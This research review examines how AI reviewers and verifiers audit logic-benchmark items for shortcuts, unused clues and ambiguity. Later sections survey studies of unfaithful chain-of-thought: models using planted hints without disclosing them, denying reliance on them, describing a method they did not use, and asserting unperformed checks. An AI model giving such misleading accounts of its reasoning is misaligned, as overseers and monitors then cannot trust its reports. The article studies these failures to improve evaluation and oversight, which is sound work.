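The reviewer checks the background first, then the questions, then coverage, meaning whether the finished item does what the decider planned. In HyperLogic, Zhang and colleagues let the reviewer consult the original goals only at the third stage, and only to look for serious drift from them. This order makes sense because a reviewer who starts with the plan may see the planned difficulty in the text even if it is not there.

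The LLMEval-Logic reviewer looks for a master rule, clues that no later question uses, counterfactuals that need no recomputation, and uncertainty caused by a missing rule. Reading the item reveals some of these problems more reliably than others.

A master rule is easy to see when it is a single sentence, such as "Ana attends alone" in the dinner item, which makes the other rules irrelevant to the guest list. It is harder to see when the same information is spread over several places.

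In a short item, a reviewer can also trace a clue to a later question. In the reunion item, the ambiguous guests lead to "many old friends", then to Rule 2, and then to the question about the cancelled call. This shows that the clue is connected to the question, but the clue may still not affect the answer, because another rule can lead to the same answer without it.

Reviewing an item by reading alone is least reliable for counterfactual questions. In the dinner item, adding R5 spoiled the question about withdrawing R3, because a solver who kept the old conclusion about Ben then got the right count. R5 looks harmless and the question's wording is the same with or without it, so a reviewer can tell the good counterfactual from the bad one only by solving the item, which means working out the worlds.

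Zhang and colleagues tell the HyperLogic reviewer to judge each question alone, and not to assume that a solver can reuse work from another question. This is a sensible way to find questions that depend on each other's answers, but models answer all the sub-questions of a Base item together. A model that has listed the reunion's twelve worlds once can use the list to answer whether the speaker may go, whether the speaker must go, and in how many worlds the speaker goes. Such questions explicitly count as independent under the HyperLogic instructions, so a set of five may involve much less than five times the work of one. Counterfactual questions are valuable partly because the model has to revise its list to answer them.

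### Uncertainty that comes from the situation

Suppose a committee has one free seat and only one qualified candidate, and readers are asked whether that candidate will sit on the committee. If the text doesn't specify whether a qualified candidate automatically gets the seat, or whether the seat may stay empty, the answer seems to be "not necessarily". This uncertainty exists only because the author forgot to state a rule, and another reader could just as reasonably assume that the seat must be filled.

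In the LLMEval-Logic instructions for revising a background, Zhang and colleagues set requirements for items that involve places, quotas or slots. The background must state whether meeting the conditions secures a place, when a place may stay vacant, and what step lies between qualifying for a place and formally occupying it. The background proposer must also imagine a solver who argues that because a record belongs to someone, that person holds the slot. If no sentence in the background allows that inference, the proposer must add what is missing.

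Under the instructions, uncertainty should preferably have a cause inside the story, such as evidence of doubtful origin, a display fault or an observation that nobody made. A missing signature on a form doesn't prove that the person was absent, so the solver should keep both possibilities open unless the text settles the matter elsewhere. An item about the same committee could have genuine uncertainty if the committee's rules were complete but a damaged record left the candidate's qualification in doubt.

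One uncertain fact should affect at least two questions. The answer to the first, the *direct uncertainty question*, shows the uncertainty openly, for example as a list of outcomes or "not unique". In the second, the *propagation question*, the same fact changes a later conclusion. Using both makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising a familiar cue. A model may have learned to answer "it can't be determined" whenever a text mentions conflicting messages, which could be enough for the direct question but won't produce the right list of consequences for the propagation question.

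Xiaomai's status plays this part in the reunion item. It determines whether Rule 1 can apply while the client call stands, and it affects the combinations again when the call is cancelled:

| Xiaomai's status | Combinations with the call | Combinations if the call is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely going | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Definitely not going | None | 2 and 3; 3 |
| Unsettled | None | 3 |

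A reviewer can test a proposed propagation question in the same way, by fixing the uncertain fact at each of its values and checking whether the answer changes. "Does the speaker go if the call is cancelled?" fails this test because Rule 3 applies regardless of Xiaomai. The answer is yes for every value, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

The LLMEval-Logic reviewer must report a defect if an item has no uncertainty of this kind, or only one isolated question about it. The verifier later rechecks whether the second question depends on the same fact.

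### Objections that need proof

The HyperLogic reviewer does a similar job under stricter rules of evidence. It may report only 15 kinds of issue. Eight are *hard*, meaning they block the item, and seven are *soft*. For every hard issue, Zhang and colleagues require a reproducible witness, a concrete demonstration that someone else could check.

| Hard issue | What the reviewer has to show |
|---|---|
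| The background is missing, or there are no usable questions (two issues) | The gap itself |
| A question needs another question's result | Which result, and why the question cannot be solved without it |
| One question asks for several final answers | A list of those answers |
| A question's limits are unclear | Two reasonable readings with different answers |
| The background leaves the range of possibilities open | Two ways to complete the text that give different answers, or the missing rule and its effect |
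| The uncertainty comes from a missing rule or an undefined priority | The rule, and how it affects the answer |
| The author has forced a question into an unsuitable type | The unnatural question |

For example, the reviewer could offer the two readings of the ambiguous dinner rule "Ana or Dov attends" as a witness, because they allow different numbers of guest lists.

Before reporting the issue, the reviewer must try to refute its own witness. Here it would search the item for a sentence that settles the matter, such as "the two may also come together". If it finds one, it must drop the objection or reduce it to an accurate soft issue. Words like "possibly" or "seemingly" are not enough to support a hard issue. If a claim can be computed, the reviewer must first test it with a small enumeration or truth check.

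Other rules narrow what counts as a defect. A question that asks for one final answer is still one question, even if the solver must examine six branches to reach it. Two questions that share the same background do not necessarily depend on each other. These rules were probably added in response to false alarms. They also help keep items difficult, because splitting a demanding question into steps makes it easier.

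The HyperLogic reviewer must also treat the documentation supplied with an item as unverified. The LLMEval-Logic reviewer receives the original problem, the plans and the full proposals along with the candidate item. HyperLogic leaves out the original problem, and its prompt labels the dependency table as a set of *claims*. A branch or dependency counts only if it appears in the item or follows from its text. This is better for finding unused clues, because a table row that explains why a clue matters can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong.

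However, a reviewer must demonstrate a defect to block an item but doesn't have to demonstrate anything to pass it. This works well for a missing rule, because two conflicting readings prove the defect in a few lines. A shortcut is also easy to prove, by writing it out, but there is no such short proof that an item has no shortcut. A reviewer who approves an item implicitly asserts that it has none, and failing to find one is weak evidence if the search was brief.

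### Which defects block an item

The hard issues mostly concern items without a definite answer or questions that graders cannot score cleanly. The seven soft issues in HyperLogic cover the other kind of weakness:

- The background states a derived answer or nearly the whole solution.
- Too many questions merely restate a single rule.
- A solver can bypass the background by picking out a few facts.
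- The strategies do not work together.
- The clues do not work together.
- The search is too small to be a challenge.
- The item is not clearly harder than its source.

The six soft issues in LLMEval-Logic cover mostly the same problems. So in both versions, shortcuts and unused clues fall mainly under soft issues, and neither has its own code. They appear as evidence instead, because Zhang and colleagues require each issue report to name the background clues that turned out not to matter.

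This ranking is defensible if the only concern is whether the answer key is right, since an item with a shortcut still has a correct answer. It is harder to defend if the goal is to interpret scores. Reviewers will probably notice a question with two readings when strong models disagree with the key, but a shortcut helps all the models answer correctly, so nobody has a reason to look at the question again.

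Formally, the reviewer in both versions may not approve an item while any issue remains, hard or soft. But other parts of the LLMEval-Logic prompts refer to soft issues that the reviewer has "residual-accepted", which the verifier is told to record without blocking the item for them again. The reviewer can never accept packing several questions into one in this way. The most natural reading is that the ban on approval governs the reviewer's verdict, while the surrounding program can let an item continue with known soft defects. If so, an item in the finished benchmark may contain a weakness that the reviewer noticed and reported. LLMEval describes the rule more simply, saying that a rewrite enters the benchmark only if it passes both review and verification.

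An item with a blocking defect goes back for repair. In LLMEval-Logic, a second decider turns the reviewer's complaints into a list of changes, and the proposers carry them out. If the reviewer has named a faulty question, the proposers must rewrite, split or delete it, and can't just add a better one next to it.

When an item is criticized as too easy, the default is to strengthen the background first and then the questions. But any new rule can overlap with an old one, as R5 did in the dinner item, and make a previously necessary clue removable. A reviewer who mainly checks whether the requested change was made could miss this. HyperLogic partly guards against it by asking for the smallest sufficient repair and a note of what the repair must leave unchanged.

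Research on exam questions suggests that repairing an item can change what it tests. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews fourteen studies of automated checking and revision. In a study by Firoozi and colleagues (2025), an AI system revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content. A repaired logic item could likewise be clearly worded but require different reasoning from what its author planned.

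### How much an AI reviewer can see

By reading an item, a reviewer can find defects that are visible in one place, such as a question that contains two requests or a missing rule that leaves two readings the reviewer can write down. Reading is less suited to deciding which clues the item needs, because a clue's importance depends on all the other clues.

The HyperLogic-Hard questions about minimal explanation cores require a closely related judgement, because a model has to find a set of contradictory rules and confirm that every rule in it is needed. All seven models had a code sandbox, and they averaged 15.3% on these questions both with and without the modelling library. On the easiest of the benchmark's other kinds of minimal set, they averaged 40.1% without the library and 44.9% with it.

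Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to trace how several rules together cause a contradiction and to check that each rule is necessary. If so, an AI reviewer's statement that "every clue in this item matters" deserves little trust, especially since the reviewer's prompt doesn't mention code or a solver.

The evidence is indirect, however, and the reviewer's task is easier in several ways. The models were answering questions and had to name an exact set, while a reviewer can help by finding a single idle clue. HyperLogic-Hard items also have far larger search spaces than an item like the reunion, which has twelve worlds. Many questions combine several strategies, so the minimal core may not be the only reason for the low score. A set of contradictory rules also differs from a set of useful clues, though both require testing what happens when one member is removed. The seven models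 date from the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The figure shows that judging necessity can be very hard for capable models, but it doesn't give an error rate for reviewers.

Studies of AI reviewers mostly concern multiple-choice questions, which are shorter than logic items and have different faults. *BenchMarker* had 23 AI models judge whether questions broke any of 19 writing rules, then compared their verdicts with human labels. The best model on benchmark questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human label 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "no flaw". Gemini's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53.

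For shortcuts, GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.61, but it had more than the item's text to work from. Models first tried to answer each question from the answer options alone and to guess what the question had been, and GPT-5 then compared the guess with the real question. A reviewer reading a logic item before anyone answers it has no such attempt to examine.

High accuracy can be especially misleading when most verdicts should be "no flaw". Moore and Diana give the example of SAQUET, an automated checker for the same kind of writing rules. Its verdicts were right in 94.13% of 5,149 cases, but a program that never reported a flaw would have scored 93.09%. SAQUET did well on faults with a fixed form, such as the option "none of the above", but much worse on "gratuitous information", the fault most similar to an unused clue. Its F1 score on that fault was between 0 and 0.50, depending on the subject.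 (F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) These scores mean little, however, because there were only three examples of the fault.

They summarise a study by Wu and colleagues (2026; not the LogicGraph team) that shows the same pattern in dental exam questions. GPT-4 found 12 of 44 flaws, including all 7 duplicate questions but only 1 of the 23 that were off topic. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would surely find more. The gap between the two kinds of fault is still informative, because a duplicate is visible from the wording, while recognising an off-topic question requires judging its purpose.

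Giving the judge more information may help. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an AI judge that saw each maths question with its answer key and several model responses flagged invalid questions with 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the questions it flagged were invalid. This figure doesn't measure how many invalid questions the judge missed. Most of the invalid questions in that study had grading problems, which are hard to detect without seeing any answers.

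Researchers could easily test a logic reviewer directly. They could take sound items, plant a master rule in some and an unused clue in others, and leave the rest unchanged. A solver could confirm each planted defect. Counting the reviewer's hits and false alarms separately for each kind of defect would then show which kinds its approval helps rule out.

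## Checking an item again after models have answered it

A reviewer may read the dinner item with R5 and not notice that the extra rule lets a solver skip the reasoning about Cleo. The models' solutions can make this easier to see. If three models all rule out Ben using only R1, R4 and R5, without needing R2 or R3, the designer has a specific shortcut to examine.

Models' solutions can also expose a rule that the item's author forgot to write. In one LLMEval-Logic item, a laboratory's control system locks if an intrusion alarm goes off. A guard in the lobby hears a beep at 22:45, which could come from a routine screen update or an alarm. The question asks for every possible state of the system at 22:46. The reference explanation gives six states, five unlocked if the beep was routine and one locked if it was an alarm. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on the finished benchmark, Gemini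 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same list of three states, while GPT-5.4 Pro listed seven. All three models included a state missing from the reference explanation, in which the beep was routine but the system had locked anyway.

Zhang and colleagues count this as an error by each model. They exclude the extra state because there is no evidence of an alarm at any other moment. Yet the instructions they used to produce the answers forbid treating an unobserved event as one that didn't happen. Adding a sentence saying that the guard would have heard any alarm would rule out the extra state. When three models add the same state, the item's author should at least check that the text excludes it.

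LLMEval-Logic includes this kind of inspection in the process of building the benchmark. After the reviewer approves an item, three models answer it, an *adjudicator* settles their disagreements, and the verifier judges the item again, this time seeing the answers.

### How the models answer

GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer every sub-question in parallel. For each one, they give an answer and a justification of two to four sentences, which should name the key clues and the main intermediate step. To avoid common mistakes, they are instructed to consider every possibility when asked for a list or count, solve counterfactual questions afresh, and keep a possibility open if the background leaves it open.

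The adjudicator, also GPT-5.4 Pro, then writes the final answers. Zhang and colleagues tell it not to decide by vote. If the three models agree, it normally keeps their answer. If they disagree, it uses the item's text to decide which answer is right, and it may solve the question again if none of the three seems reliable. On the laboratory question, a vote would have chosen the list from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves out four of the six correct states. The adjudicator also writes a new justification of two to four sentences that doesn't mention the other models.

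This procedure is designed to get answers right, but it makes the solutions less useful as evidence about the item. The warnings steer the models away from shortcuts that an ordinary test-taker might use. Models that take the finished benchmark get a much shorter prompt, which only reminds them to answer counterfactual questions under the changed condition. The adjudicator can also hide a shortcut, because if one model finds a quick route and the other two take a long one, the final justification may describe only the long one. The verifier's instructions cover only final answers and reasoning.

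A more serious problem is that the answering prompt has fields for the complete background and question proposals, which contain the dependency table and a list of the clues each question is supposed to require. Unless the program removes those parts, a model asked to name the key clues can copy them from the author's list. Its justification would then match the design even if the question doesn't depend on those clues.

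### What the verifier checks

The verifier is GPT-5.4 Pro again. It receives the item, the plans behind it, the answers and the reviewer's verdict, and it carries out four audits in a fixed order:

1. **Answers.** Does every question have a complete answer of the right type, with nothing missing, added or miscounted?
2. **Reasoning.** Does each justification use key clues, contain a real intermediate step and support the answer?
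3. **Leakage.** Do the solutions show that a shallow path works? Which clues did nobody use? Did a counterfactual need only a local substitution, or a list no full search? Did the reasoning turn something unknown into a definite "no"?
4. **Reviewer misses.** Did the reviewer approve an item that the solutions show to be too easy?

For the dinner question "Does Ben attend?", the answer "no" passes the first audit, and the argument through R1, R4 and R5 passes the second. That argument doesn't use R2 or R3, so the leakage audit should check whether another question depends on them. If the item also asks for the two counts of guest lists, R3 affects one count, but deleting R2 changes no answer as long as R5 is there. The verifier should therefore send the item back.

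What happens next depends on whether the verifier blames the answers or the item:

| What the verifier finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| Missing, extra or wrong entries, or a miscount | A model repairs the answer |
| A correct answer with unsound reasoning | A model repairs the answer |
| One rule solves the item, or key clues go unused | The proposers redesign the item |
| A counterfactual question needs no recomputation | The proposers redesign the item |
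| Uncertainty comes from a missing rule, or affects only one question | The proposers redesign the item |
| The range of candidates is open, or one question contains several | The proposers redesign the item |
| A soft weakness of a type the reviewer already accepted | The verifier records it without blocking the item |

In an answer repair, GPT-5.4 Pro sees the old answers and the verifier's feedback, and the item stays the same. This is the right remedy for a miscount, but it is questionable for a correct answer with unsound reasoning, because the question may not test the reasoning it was written for. In the reunion item, for example, a model that wrongly treats Xiaomai's status as settled still answers yes to "Does the speaker go if the client call is cancelled?" If the verifier reports bad reasoning, a model writes a better justification and the weak question stays in the item. The leakage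 audit could catch the same fault as a design problem, but the verifier has to decide which problem is the main one.

Shortcuts and unused clues are mainly soft issues, so under the last row a solution may show that an item has one of these flaws without the item being blocked.

Checking which clues the justifications mention is also an unreliable way to find unused ones. The published explanation for the reunion question about the cancelled call mentions that Rule 4 stays blocked because the venue isn't crowded, so a verifier would count Rule 4 and the message about the extra tables as used. But the question asks only which of Rules 1 to 3 apply, so deleting Rule 4 doesn't change the answer. A verifier can just as easily count a used clue as unused, because a few sentences can't mention every clue behind a count of twelve worlds. A clue missing from the justifications is a good candidate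 for the deletion test, but its absence alone doesn't show that it's unused.

### What the construction logs record

Of the 254 items that entered this process, 224 completed it. The other 30 used up their permitted attempts before any version passed. Zhang and colleagues give the following statistics for the 224 completed items (the item counts are the percentages converted back into whole numbers):

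| Event | Items with at least one | Share | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign for any reason | 200 | 89.3% | 4.0 |
| Return by the reviewer | 181 | 80.8% | 2.9 |
| Return by the verifier | 130 | 58.0% | 1.1 |
| Answer repair | 132 | 58.9% | 1.2 |

The average completed item went through five versions. The reviewer rejected 2.9 of them, the verifier rejected 1.1, and one passed both.

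These averages give a rough rate at which the verifier overturned the reviewer's approvals. If the reviewer examined the item afresh each time the verifier returned it, each return cancelled one approval, and the final approval stood. The average item then had 2.1 approvals, of which 1.1, or about 52%, failed. The rate for all 254 items must be at least this high, because any approvals that the 30 unfinished items received also failed.

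The verifier rejected items only slightly less often after a redesign. It overturned the first approval for 130 of the 224 items, or 58%. It returned items about 246 times in total, so about 116 returns came after the proposers had worked on the verifier's complaints and the reviewer had approved the new version. The verifier therefore overturned about 47% of the later approvals, though the figure could be anywhere from 45% to 50% because the published average is rounded. The repairs may have introduced new faults, as R5 did in the dinner item, or the items that came back may have been the hardest to fix. The verifier may also tend to find something to criticise in any item.

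After the 224 items had passed both checks, people removed 34 more (15%) as ambiguous or redundant, leaving the 190 in the benchmark. A redundant item may be sound and only resemble another, so the share with real faults is unknown. But if even a few of the 34 were ambiguous, both models had approved items that a human reader rejected.

### Do the two checks complement each other?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 58.0% that the reviewer and the verifier are complementary. They argue that reading alone cannot find flaws that appear only when solutions expose a shallow path or an unused clue. This is plausible, and the dinner example shows how it could happen, but the logs record only that the verifier disagreed with the reviewer, not which of the two was right.

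A verifier that decided by coin toss would overturn half of all approvals and return each item once on average. According to the logs, the real verifier overturned 52% of approvals and returned each item 1.1 times on average. It had to give reasons and surely did better than a coin, but we can't prove that from these totals. For the same reason, the reviewer's high rejection rate shows that it didn't approve everything, as Zhang and colleagues say, but not that it rejected the right items.

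The reviewer and the verifier returned the same items somewhat more often than chance would suggest. At least one of them returned 200 items. By subtraction, both returned 111, only the reviewer returned 70, and only the verifier returned 19. The verifier returned 61% of the 181 items that the reviewer also returned, compared with 44% (19) of the 43 items that the reviewer never objected to. Part of this overlap is automatic, because every return by the verifier led to another review and another chance for the reviewer to object.

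Even if most of the verifier's objections were correct, the solutions may not be the reason it found more faults. The reviewer and the verifier were different models, and each had other jobs in the same process:

| Model | Roles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Decider, answerer, adjudicator, answer repair, verifier |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Question proposer, reviewer, answerer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Background proposer, answerer |

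Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed questions it had written. If it was lenient towards them, a different model would have found more faults even without seeing any solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro judged items against its own plans, and it judged answers it had helped to write, had selected and had sometimes repaired. A misreading it made while answering could easily persist through all of these steps.

Its answer audit in particular gives some reason to worry. GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with the finished benchmark's answer key on about 68% of the Hard sub-questions (the average of its published scores on ordinary and counterfactual questions). The key can be more accurate than any single model, because it draws on three models and repeated repairs, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But confirming that a list is complete means searching for missing entries, which is most of the work of making the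 list.

A fairly simple experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers could show GPT-5.4 Pro the versions that the reviewer approved, once with the solutions and once without, in separate sessions. If it rejects as many versions with the solutions as without them, a second reader is useful but the solutions add nothing. They should also run the Gemini reviewer again on the same versions, because a model that often reverses its own verdict will seem to disagree with any other judge. Human experts or a solver would also have to check a sample of the objections, since a higher rejection rate is no improvement if the extra rejections are mistaken.

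Nobody has published an independent count of the defects that both checks missed. Outsiders could do one for the finished benchmark, because LLMEval has released 152 of the 190 Hard items. If they examined a random 50 and found no shortcuts or unused clues, they could be 95% confident that such defects affect no more than about 6% of the released items. That count would measure the combined result of review, verification and human curation. To measure the reviewer alone, they would need the versions that it approved and the verifier later rejected.

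### What HyperLogic changed

In HyperLogic, Zhang and colleagues removed answering and verification from the writing process. Two AI agents from different companies translate the finished item into formal rules, and solvers compute the answers. One part of the old leakage audit remains: the reviewer should report, as a soft issue, any background that states a derived answer or nearly the whole solution. This covers only giveaways visible in the text.

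The main advantage is that models can write items they can't solve. In LLMEval-Logic, an item can pass only if the models produce answers and justifications that the verifier accepts, so the process tends to discard questions they can't solve. HyperLogic-Hard could hardly have been built under that rule, because no model answers more than 16% of its items correctly without tools. The change also means that GPT-5.4 Pro no longer plans an item, answers it and then approves its own answer.

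The drawback is that no one looks at how a solver reaches the answer before an item is released. The new translations can't replace that check, since a translator has to encode every rule, including those a solver could ignore, and its notes won't reveal a shortcut. The finished encodings can be used for deletion tests, which give much better evidence of an unused clue than a model's justification does. But those tests find only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to look for, and a model trying to answer the question may use one that the designer never imagined.

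In the HyperLogic evaluation, seven models answered each Base item three times, producing thousands of attempts. Zhang and colleagues used another model to sort every incorrect answer into one of nine types of error. The correct answers would be more useful for a leakage audit, particularly those on items that weaker models also get right.

Looking for correct answers that took little reasoning is probably not enough to find shortcuts, judging by the published response lengths. On the hardest third of the Base items, the median correct response from Claude Opus 5 used 73,400 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the median from Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro used 11,900. Doubao may have taken shortcuts, written more concisely, or solved only the easier items in that group. Long reasoning doesn't prove that an item needs it either, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 each wrote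 more than 6,000 tokens on average after drafting a complete answer.

### Can written reasoning reveal a shortcut?

The verifier's leakage audit depends on a justification reflecting something about how the model found the answer, which sometimes isn't the case. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked how it had found the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model and this is a single type of problem, but the verifier is in a similar situation because it also reads a short explanation written for somebody else.

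The reasoning audit can't detect this kind of mismatch, because it checks whether a justification supports its answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) points out that a model can produce consistent reasoning entirely after reaching its answer. It also summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompts of reasoning models. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, when models used a hint, their written reasoning revealed it less than 20% of the time. Walden and Wanner found in 2026 that models deny relying on hints even when asked directly. A master rule differs from a planted hint because it is a legitimate part of the item, so a model should be less likely to leave it out. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a model didn't use a clue just because it didn't mention it.

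Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting anything. In one experiment they asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river lies south of a place and whether the place lies south of the river. Some models answered no to both and gave a different plausible argument each time. By a strict criterion, this happened on 13.5% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

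Their other experiment is closer to a leakage audit. They took correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and searched the written solutions for clearly illogical steps. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which a certain equation has solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" showed there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The final answer was correct, but the solution contained no such examination.

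This is mildly encouraging for using a verifier, because the gap was visible in the text. An AI judge found such gaps by answering eight yes-or-no questions about each important step, and people then reviewed the steps it flagged. On problems from a later exam, they confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% overall. So some problems are more likely than others to produce shortcuts, and an item audit needs to identify them. But their procedure was much more thorough than the LLMEval-Logic audit, where one model answers general questions about a whole item. It also examined full solutions, whereas a four-sentence justification can omit the illogical step.

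All the models in that study are old, and those with extended reasoning took fewer such shortcuts than those without it. More recently, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* whether a reader can tell which steps in a solution matter. They cut a model's reasoning after each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. A step matters if it substantially changes that probability. In one geometry solution, the model wondered at two points whether it had made a mistake. The two steps looked almost identical, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

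When AI judges read the solutions to identify the important steps, they scored above a simple baseline but far below the best achievable score. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers and much less on solutions with right ones. This limits the benefit for leakage audits, which mainly concern right answers. Du and colleagues used small models (up to 8 billion parameters) and mathematics problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to logic items.

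*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found the opposite pattern on a related task. It tested automatic measures for spotting reasoning that human labellers had judged unfaithful. None of the measures was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, while three were moderately informative on right ones. The two results are compatible because a step can be important in a solution that is unfaithful as a whole. Neither study supports relying on a model's reading of a correct solution to decide whether an item has a shortcut.

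A benchmark designer doesn't always need to know how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that whether written reasoning reflects a model's computation and whether it helps a monitor are separate claims, each needing its own evidence. That distinction matters here because a valid written argument from R1, R4 and R5 shows that the item has that shortcut, even if the model found the answer another way. A solver can quickly confirm the argument. If the model writes the longer argument through Cleo, the designer learns almost nothing, because the shortcut may still exist and the model may even have used it.

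Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. The verifier's objections therefore deserve more weight than its approvals, if it writes out the shortcut it has found. The LLMEval-Logic verifier must report issues and give a one-sentence reason for a repair, but it isn't instructed to give a demonstration that someone else could check, as the HyperLogic reviewer must for hard issues.

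To find out whether a model depends on a shortcut, researchers have to remove it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as a response whose answer passes while a hint or loophole is present and fails once it is removed, however convincing the written steps are. In the dinner item, a researcher could delete R5 and ask again whether Ben can attend. The correct answer is still no, but the model now has to reason through Cleo to reach it.

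## Experiments that hide or delete part of an item

Deleting R5 from the dinner item is an example of a more general method, in which an experimenter withholds information that a question should require and checks whether a model can still answer it. If the model can, the answer can be reached without that information.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) applied the method to TruthfulQA, ignoring the questions and looking only at the style of the answers. TruthfulQA tests whether AI models repeat common misconceptions, and its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones.

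### Guessing the truth from style

Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much hedging it contains, how many words it has, how long the words are, and how often they repeat. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715, where guessing would give 0.5. Without the negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

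Part of this pattern is natural, because the honest answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". The patterns in other benchmarks are harder to justify. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the same six features give an AUC of 0.973.

To repair TruthfulQA, the team wrote a procedure called Audit-Prune, which deletes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern:

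1. For each pair and each feature, measure how far the true answer differs from the false one.
2. Ignore the difference if it runs against the trend in the whole dataset.
3. Multiply each remaining difference by the weight that the classifier gives to that feature, and add up the results.
4. Delete the pair with the highest total, retrain the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit.
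5. Put back any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUC over the limit again.

Retraining after each deletion is essential. When Namjoo and colleagues calculated the totals only once and deleted pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With retraining and a limit of 0.53, they kept 476 pairs, on which the classifier was right 52.2% of the time. Many true answers in this smaller set may still begin with "No", because pairs that run against the trend get low totals and tend to stay, which balances the others.

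Pruning hardly changed the ranking of 14 AI models. The rank correlation between the pruned and full benchmarks was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size, so style probably doesn't explain most of the differences between those models.

The team also had an AI model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer hedges, runs longer and opens with a negation. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. The team trained nine text classifiers on the full benchmark and again on the pruned one. Five did significantly better on the reversed pairs after pruning. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training it on a random 476 pairs gave 24.2%, so the improvement did not come from the smaller training set. Pruning weakened the cues but did not remove them, since 45.0% is still worse than guessing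 and the six-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong.

It is also an expensive remedy for a small benchmark. If HyperLogic-Base lost the same proportion of its 195 items, about 118 would remain.

### Four ways to withhold information

The same idea gives four tests for a logic benchmark. Each test needs its own baseline, because a score means little unless you know what a model could get without reasoning.

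| Test | Baseline | What success suggests | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without background | Always giving the most common answer | The wording or general knowledge gives the answer away | This model found no such cue |
| Answer options without question | Chance, adjusted for the model's favourite position | Something marks the right option | This model found no such mark |
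| One rule only | The model's score with no background | The rule may be a master rule | The answer needs more rules, or the model missed the shortcut |
| All clues but one | The model's score on the full item | The answer doesn't need the clue, or another clue replaces it | The clue matters, or the deletion broke the item |

To test the question without its background, the experimenter shows a model only "Can Ben attend?" and tells it to answer anyway. If the correct answer is "no" for 60% of a benchmark's yes-or-no questions, a program that always outputs "no" scores 60%, so the model has to beat 60% rather than 50%. One advantage of questions that ask for counts or full lists is their much lower baseline.

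In the one-rule test, the experimenter shows the model the question with only R1, then with only R2, and so on, and grades each reply against the answer key for the full item. The model's score with no rules is the right baseline because some questions, such as "Can Cleo attend?", need no rules.

Deleting a single clue can change the correct answer, so the experimenter needs separate answer keys for the full and shortened items. A solver can work out the key for the shortened item. Without R2, for example, the dinner has four possible guest lists instead of three. If a model still answers three, it may not have used R2 in the full item either, or it may have made an unrelated mistake. If the solver's answer stays the same but the model's changes, the clue was helping the model even though the logic didn't require it. Models' answers also vary between runs, so the experimenter should run both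 versions several times.

### Options without the question

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) ran the second test on 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and chose the right one 38.3% of the time. Always choosing A would score 28.9%. Haiku got 1,419 questions right in all eight orders, while random guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one.

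Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. The table shows how several models scored on these when they also saw only the options. The "position habit" column gives the score a model would get from its preference for certain letters alone.

| Model | Score without the question | Position habit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
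| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B shows why the baseline matters. It beats the 25% expected from random guessing only because it chooses A 92% of the time and A is correct slightly more often than the other letters.

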